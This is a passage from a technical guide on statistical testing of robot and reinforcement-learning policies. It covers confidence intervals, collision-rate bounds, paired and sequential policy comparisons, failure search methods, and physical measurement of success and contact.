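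If only 100 runs are possible, running 100 different cases once each is usually better than running ten cases ten times each, because the aim is to learn how the robot does across the whole range of cases. Repeats are useful for finding out whether a particular failure happens every time.

A physical test that compares two policies should interleave their runs in random order. If one policy runs in the morning and the other in the evening, a difference in their results could come from the light or the battery charge.

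### What 90 successes in 100 runs show

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. A good formula for success rates is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval goes from 83% to 94%. For nine successes in ten runs, it goes from 60% to 98%.

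*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, says that reporting a single success rate takes about 100 real runs for each condition, which gives a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points either way. By that standard, a test that reports separate rates for easy routes, hard routes, people, sensor faults and refusals needs about 500 runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the delivery robot makes ten runs in each of ten rooms, always succeeding in nine rooms and always failing in the tenth. It succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, but more runs in the same rooms would add no information. For a claim about new rooms, the evidence is nine successes in ten rooms, which gives a much wider interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* has the same rule for claims about unfamiliar objects, where the sample size is the number of objects, not the number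 of trials.

Runs can also affect one another. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job starts from the state the previous one left. Treating the jobs as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. If the delivery robot makes ten deliveries in a row and drifts a little further off course on each, the tester should treat the series of ten as one observation.

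### How many runs without a collision

The verdict allows no contact with people, but no number of clean runs can prove that the true contact rate is zero; they can only rule out higher rates. If contact occurs in a fraction q of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out.

| Runs, all without a collision | Highest collision rate still plausible |
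|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting a claim of less than one collision per thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a collision. If one collision occurs during the test, the number of runs needed rises to about 4,700. Even at one collision per thousand runs, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would have a collision every 20 days on average.

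Kadian and colleagues' physical tests ran at about ten runs an hour, a pace at which 3,000 runs would take about 300 hours. A simulator is much faster, but its runs support only a claim about simulated collisions, and in *RVN-Bench* the physical collision rate was six times the simulated one. The designer can use simulation to reject policies that collide too often, then limit claims about the physical robot to what the physical runs support.

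All the runs must also come from the same policy. If the team retrains the policy after 2,000 clean runs, the count starts again from zero.

### Compare two policies

Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and policy B in 80 of another 100. The difference is 10 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 19.8 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The result suggests that A is better but isn't conclusive. If the true rates are 90% and 80%, a test with 100 runs per policy detects the difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 runs per policy.

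Running both policies on the same cases usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard case is then hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the policies disagree, and checks whether they are split more unevenly than coin tosses would be likely to produce. The same totals of 90 and 80 can therefore give very different results, depending on how many cases the policies disagree on.

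| Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 0 cases | 0.002 |
| 15 cases | 5 cases | 0.04 |
| 20 cases | 10 cases | 0.10 |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. This number applies when the two policies disagree on about 30% of cases. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 230 pairs.

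Every additional policy adds comparisons. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and the usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of pairs, so each comparison needs a p-value of about 0.001 instead of 0.05. *AnyRank* (2026) eases this requirement by moving permitted error from one comparison to another as the test proceeds. For the delivery robot, it may be simpler to decide before testing which two policies to compare.

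### Stop a comparison early

A tester who finds no clear difference after 100 runs may want to add 20 more and test again. With an ordinary significance test, this raises the chance of a false positive. A tester who compares two equally good policies at the 5% level after every 20 runs, up to 100, will find a "difference" in about 14% of experiments.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results as runs accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called STEP for pass-fail results. The tester chooses the permitted error and the maximum number of runs in advance. After each pair of runs, the tester either has enough evidence to conclude that one policy is better or runs another pair. If there still isn't enough evidence at the maximum, the comparison ends without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer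 runs than the best earlier sequential tests. It assumes that every case is an independent draw from the same conditions, so the tester can't run all the easy cases first.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score with fixed limits, such as the share of a task completed or the smoothness of a movement. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

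Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy, scaled from 0 to 1. The factor ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the next pair counts, and the test chooses it from earlier pairs only. With a permitted error of 5%, the test declares the new policy better once X reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester looks.

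For example, suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each pair of runs multiplies X by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds, halves it if only the old policy succeeds, and leaves it unchanged if they tie. If the new policy wins eight pairs and loses none, X reaches 25.6 and the test ends.

On records of more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. Part of this reduction comes from using graded scores. But like a progress reward, a graded score can favour a policy that always stops nine tenths of the way to its destination over one that completes 80% of its deliveries.

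Early stopping also leaves less evidence about safety. If the comparison ends after 25 pairs and neither policy has collided, a collision rate of 11% is still plausible for each. The tester should keep running the chosen policy until there are enough collision-free runs to support the collision limit.

### Separate the policy from the training method

Two kinds of seed affect a result. The evaluation seed fixes what happens in a test run, such as where a person walks. The training seed fixes the random choices made during training, including the network's starting values. Running the same training program with a different training seed produces a different policy.

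Policies trained with the same program can score very differently. Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies with the same program on each of four small video games. In Breakout, the policies' average scores ranged from 350 to 750. Each average came from 1,000 episodes, so luck in the test runs can't explain much of that range.

To approve one saved policy for the delivery robot, the designer needs many runs of that policy and can ignore the other training seeds. To claim that a new reward works better than an old one, the designer has to train several policies with each. Suppose five policies trained with the new reward succeed in 95%, 92%, 90%, 86% and 72% of runs. Their average is 87%, and the 95% confidence interval for the average of all policies trained this way is about 76% to 98%. More test runs of the same five policies would hardly narrow the interval.

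*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises The Colosseum, a benchmark for robot arms, for using only one training seed and one evaluation seed for each method, although it evaluates hundreds of test sets.

### Search for failures

A good policy rarely fails, so most random runs reveal nothing new about its faults. A search for failures instead uses cases that seem likely to cause them.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use what the designer knows about the task. Their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), treats each case as a list of numbers, such as starting position and speed, and works as follows:

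1. For each number, the designer names the value that should be hardest, for example the highest starting speed.
2. The program draws the first case at random.
3. For each new case, it finds the number whose existing values leave the widest gap and usually places the new value near the middle of that gap, or near the end of the range if the gap is there.
4. It keeps only the earlier cases that are close to the new value and repeats step 3 for the remaining numbers.
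5. Because this procedure tries the ends of each range early, the program shifts the values if the hardest one is in the middle.

The cases therefore cover the whole range evenly, starting with the hard parts. Lin and colleagues tested PRT on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving a weak car up a hill, and keeping a walking humanoid robot upright. They chose policies that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests. MDPFuzz, one of the methods they compared, alters earlier cases and uses the reward to decide which ones to pursue.

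| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random tests to first failure | PRT tests to first failure | MDPFuzz tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 226 | 492 | 63 | 2,341 |
| Spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 | 616 |
| Car on a hill | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 |

The last three columns are averages over 20 repeats. PRT found its first failure with 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. Its advantage over some of the other search methods on the humanoid task could be due to chance.

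MDPFuzz did best on the hill because runs near the failures also earned low rewards, which led the search to the failures. (Its count apparently leaves out the 2,000 passing cases it needs to start.) On the cart, every successful run earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't be used to tell which successes were close to failing. The delivery robot's smallest clearance would guide a search better, since it shows which passing runs nearly ended in a collision.

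A search can also waste effort on near-copies of one failure. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers should look for different kinds of failure instead of as many failures as possible. The paper's search method alters starting situations, groups the results by how the policy behaved, and keeps the lowest-reward case in each group. It found more varied faults than an earlier search method without needing more tests.

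### Build a test suite that other policies can use

One policy's failures may be a poor guide to another's. Betten and colleagues took Breakout cases that one policy had failed and tested 20 other policies on them, which failed only 23.5% of the time.

Multi-Policy Test Case Selection selects cases that are difficult for policies in general. It runs each candidate case with a set of policies, 15 in the main experiment, and scores it by the share that fail. At least one policy must pass, which confirms that the case is solvable. The method then groups the cases by how differently the policies behave and by their confidence in their actions, and keeps the hardest case in each group.

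With this selection, the failure rate of the 20 other policies rose to about 40% in Breakout and by about 5 to 10 percentage points in the other three games. The grouping also made the cases more varied. In Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest cases led the policies through only 2.3 different situations per case, compared with about 31 when the method kept one case per group. The experiments counted only losses within ten steps as failures, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that take longer to show.

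A policy's failure on a test case is informative only if the case can be solved. Betten and colleagues could confirm only about 40% to 90% of one policy's failures as solvable, depending on the game and the search method. The delivery robot's designer can check this more easily, since the planner can show whether a route with enough clearance exists. The designer can then add any unsolvable case to the refusal cases. When people are in the room, the designer also needs to show that some safe sequence of actions exists.

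### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

On the cart task, the policy failed in 0.23% of random tests. PRT needed only 63 tests on average to find a failure because it tries hard cases first, so estimating the failure rate as one in 63, or 1.6%, would make it about seven times too high.

A search that finds no failures can make a policy look safer than it is. Lin and colleagues also tested a method that uses a generative model to propose cases. On the hill task, it found a failure in only one of 20 repeats. In each of the other 19, it ran 100,000 tests without finding one. If those 100,000 tests had been random, they would have ruled out a failure rate above 0.003%. The true rate in random tests was 0.056%, nearly 19 times as high. The method had concentrated on parts of the range where the policy didn't fail.

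A designer can estimate a failure rate from a biased sample if the program records the probability of drawing each case, but a search that only lists failures doesn't record those probabilities. It is simpler to search for failures and estimate the rate in separate tests. For the delivery robot, the search might begin with the narrowest permitted openings and a person who meets the robot at the tip of the wall. Each failure goes into a permanent set of cases that every later policy has to pass. The designer then estimates the collision rate from new cases drawn at random from the deliveries expected in use.

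### Measure arrival and contact on a physical robot

A simulator knows where the robot is and what it touches. In a physical test, somebody has to measure both.

A ring marked on the floor is better for judging borderline arrivals than a tracking system with an error of several centimetres. The delivery robot's body radius and success radius are both 0.20 m, so it has arrived if its whole body is inside a circle of radius 0.40 m around the goal. A person can check this by eye and measure doubtful cases with a tape.

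Even an external tracking system can't provide an independent check if it also guides the robot. In *GaussFly*, for example, the drone received its position from a motion-capture system and a radio positioning system, so an independent arrival check would need a separate measurement.

A bump sensor is a good start for detecting contact, but it can miss a light touch or an object above or below it. Video from outside the robot can show some of the contacts the sensor misses. Two people who don't know which policy was driving can watch the video and apply the written criteria. If either of them or the sensor reports contact, the tester should count it until a closer look shows otherwise. RoboArena, which compares robot policies at seven institutions, also doesn't tell its judges which policy they are watching. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, however, RoboArena reports neither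 confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

### Why criteria become looser outside the simulator

*GaussFly* counts a simulated flight as a success only if the drone reaches the goal location precisely, and it also reports collisions and path length. For safety, it counts a physical flight as a success if the drone comes within 0.5 m of the goal, and it reports no other measure for these flights.

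It is reasonable to relax a criterion if touching the target could cause damage or if the tracking system can't measure a tighter radius. But the simulated and physical success rates then measure different things. In the room that was new to the policy, the drone succeeded in 84% of simulated flights and 65% of physical ones, a gap of 19 points. Oracle success in simulation is a fairer comparison because it uses the same 0.5 m radius as the physical flights. It was 88.5%, which makes the gap 23.5 points. Some obstacles and textures also differed between simulation and reality, so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error alone.

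The physical result comes from 20 flights, so its interval is 43% to 82%. In the training room, the drone succeeded in 80% of 20 flights, with an interval of 58% to 92%. These intervals overlap too much to show whether the new room was harder. Without a collision rate, readers also can't tell whether the seven failed flights in the new room were crashes or harmless misses.

A designer who has to loosen a criterion for the physical test should also score the simulated runs by the looser version and report both scores. The designer should still keep the safety checks, because they exist to prevent physical contact.

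### A physical test of robots that follow directions

Wang and colleagues used a wheeled robot to test two systems that follow written directions. They chose ten places, including laboratories, cafés, homes and a garden, and set ten tasks in each. Both systems ran every task once, with the same starting positions and directions, for 200 runs in total.

CLASH uses a 360° camera to choose the next point to drive to. A separate program then drives the robot there, using a laser scanner and a map it builds on the way. JanusVLN takes images from a single forward-facing camera and directly outputs small movements, such as 25 cm forwards or a 15° turn.

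A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 3 m of the target, measured in a straight line. Strict success also required the final position to match the directions. For example, a robot told to stop once it was out of the door did not meet the strict criterion if it stopped just inside. A collision ended the run.

| Measure | CLASH | JanusVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 66% | 61% |
| Physical success | 51% | 22% |
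| Physical strict success | 37% | 17% |
| Physical oracle success | 67% | 27% |
| Collisions | 7% | 51% |

The simulated results are only 5 points apart, but the physical ones differ by 29 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 16 to 42 points. That difference is too large to attribute to chance with 100 runs each. But the systems also had different cameras, and only CLASH used the laser scanner to avoid obstacles, so the result doesn't show that choosing points to drive to is better than choosing small movements. Wang and colleagues note the same limitation.

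Most of JanusVLN's failures were collisions, while most of CLASH's failed runs ended without one. Simulated tests can hide collision failures because some simulators let a robot slide along obstacles.

CLASH's 7% collision rate shows why the number of places matters. All seven collisions happened in two of the ten places, where steps were too low for the laser scanner to detect. The robot collided in about 35% of its runs there. In another building, the rate could be close to zero or several times 7%, depending on whether the building has low steps. A designer who read only the average might try to make the robot more cautious everywhere, when it needs a sensor that can detect the steps.

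The strict criterion turned 14 of CLASH's 51 successes into failures. These would have been hard to find in simulation, because somebody has to judge whether a position matches the instruction. The delivery robot avoids this problem because it has a marked goal, but the problem would arise if people could tell the robot to leave a parcel "by the printer".

Some of the smaller comparisons are too uncertain to use. On instructions that required the robot to turn back, CLASH succeeded in none of ten runs and JanusVLN in two of ten. A system with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time, so this result doesn't show which system follows these instructions better.
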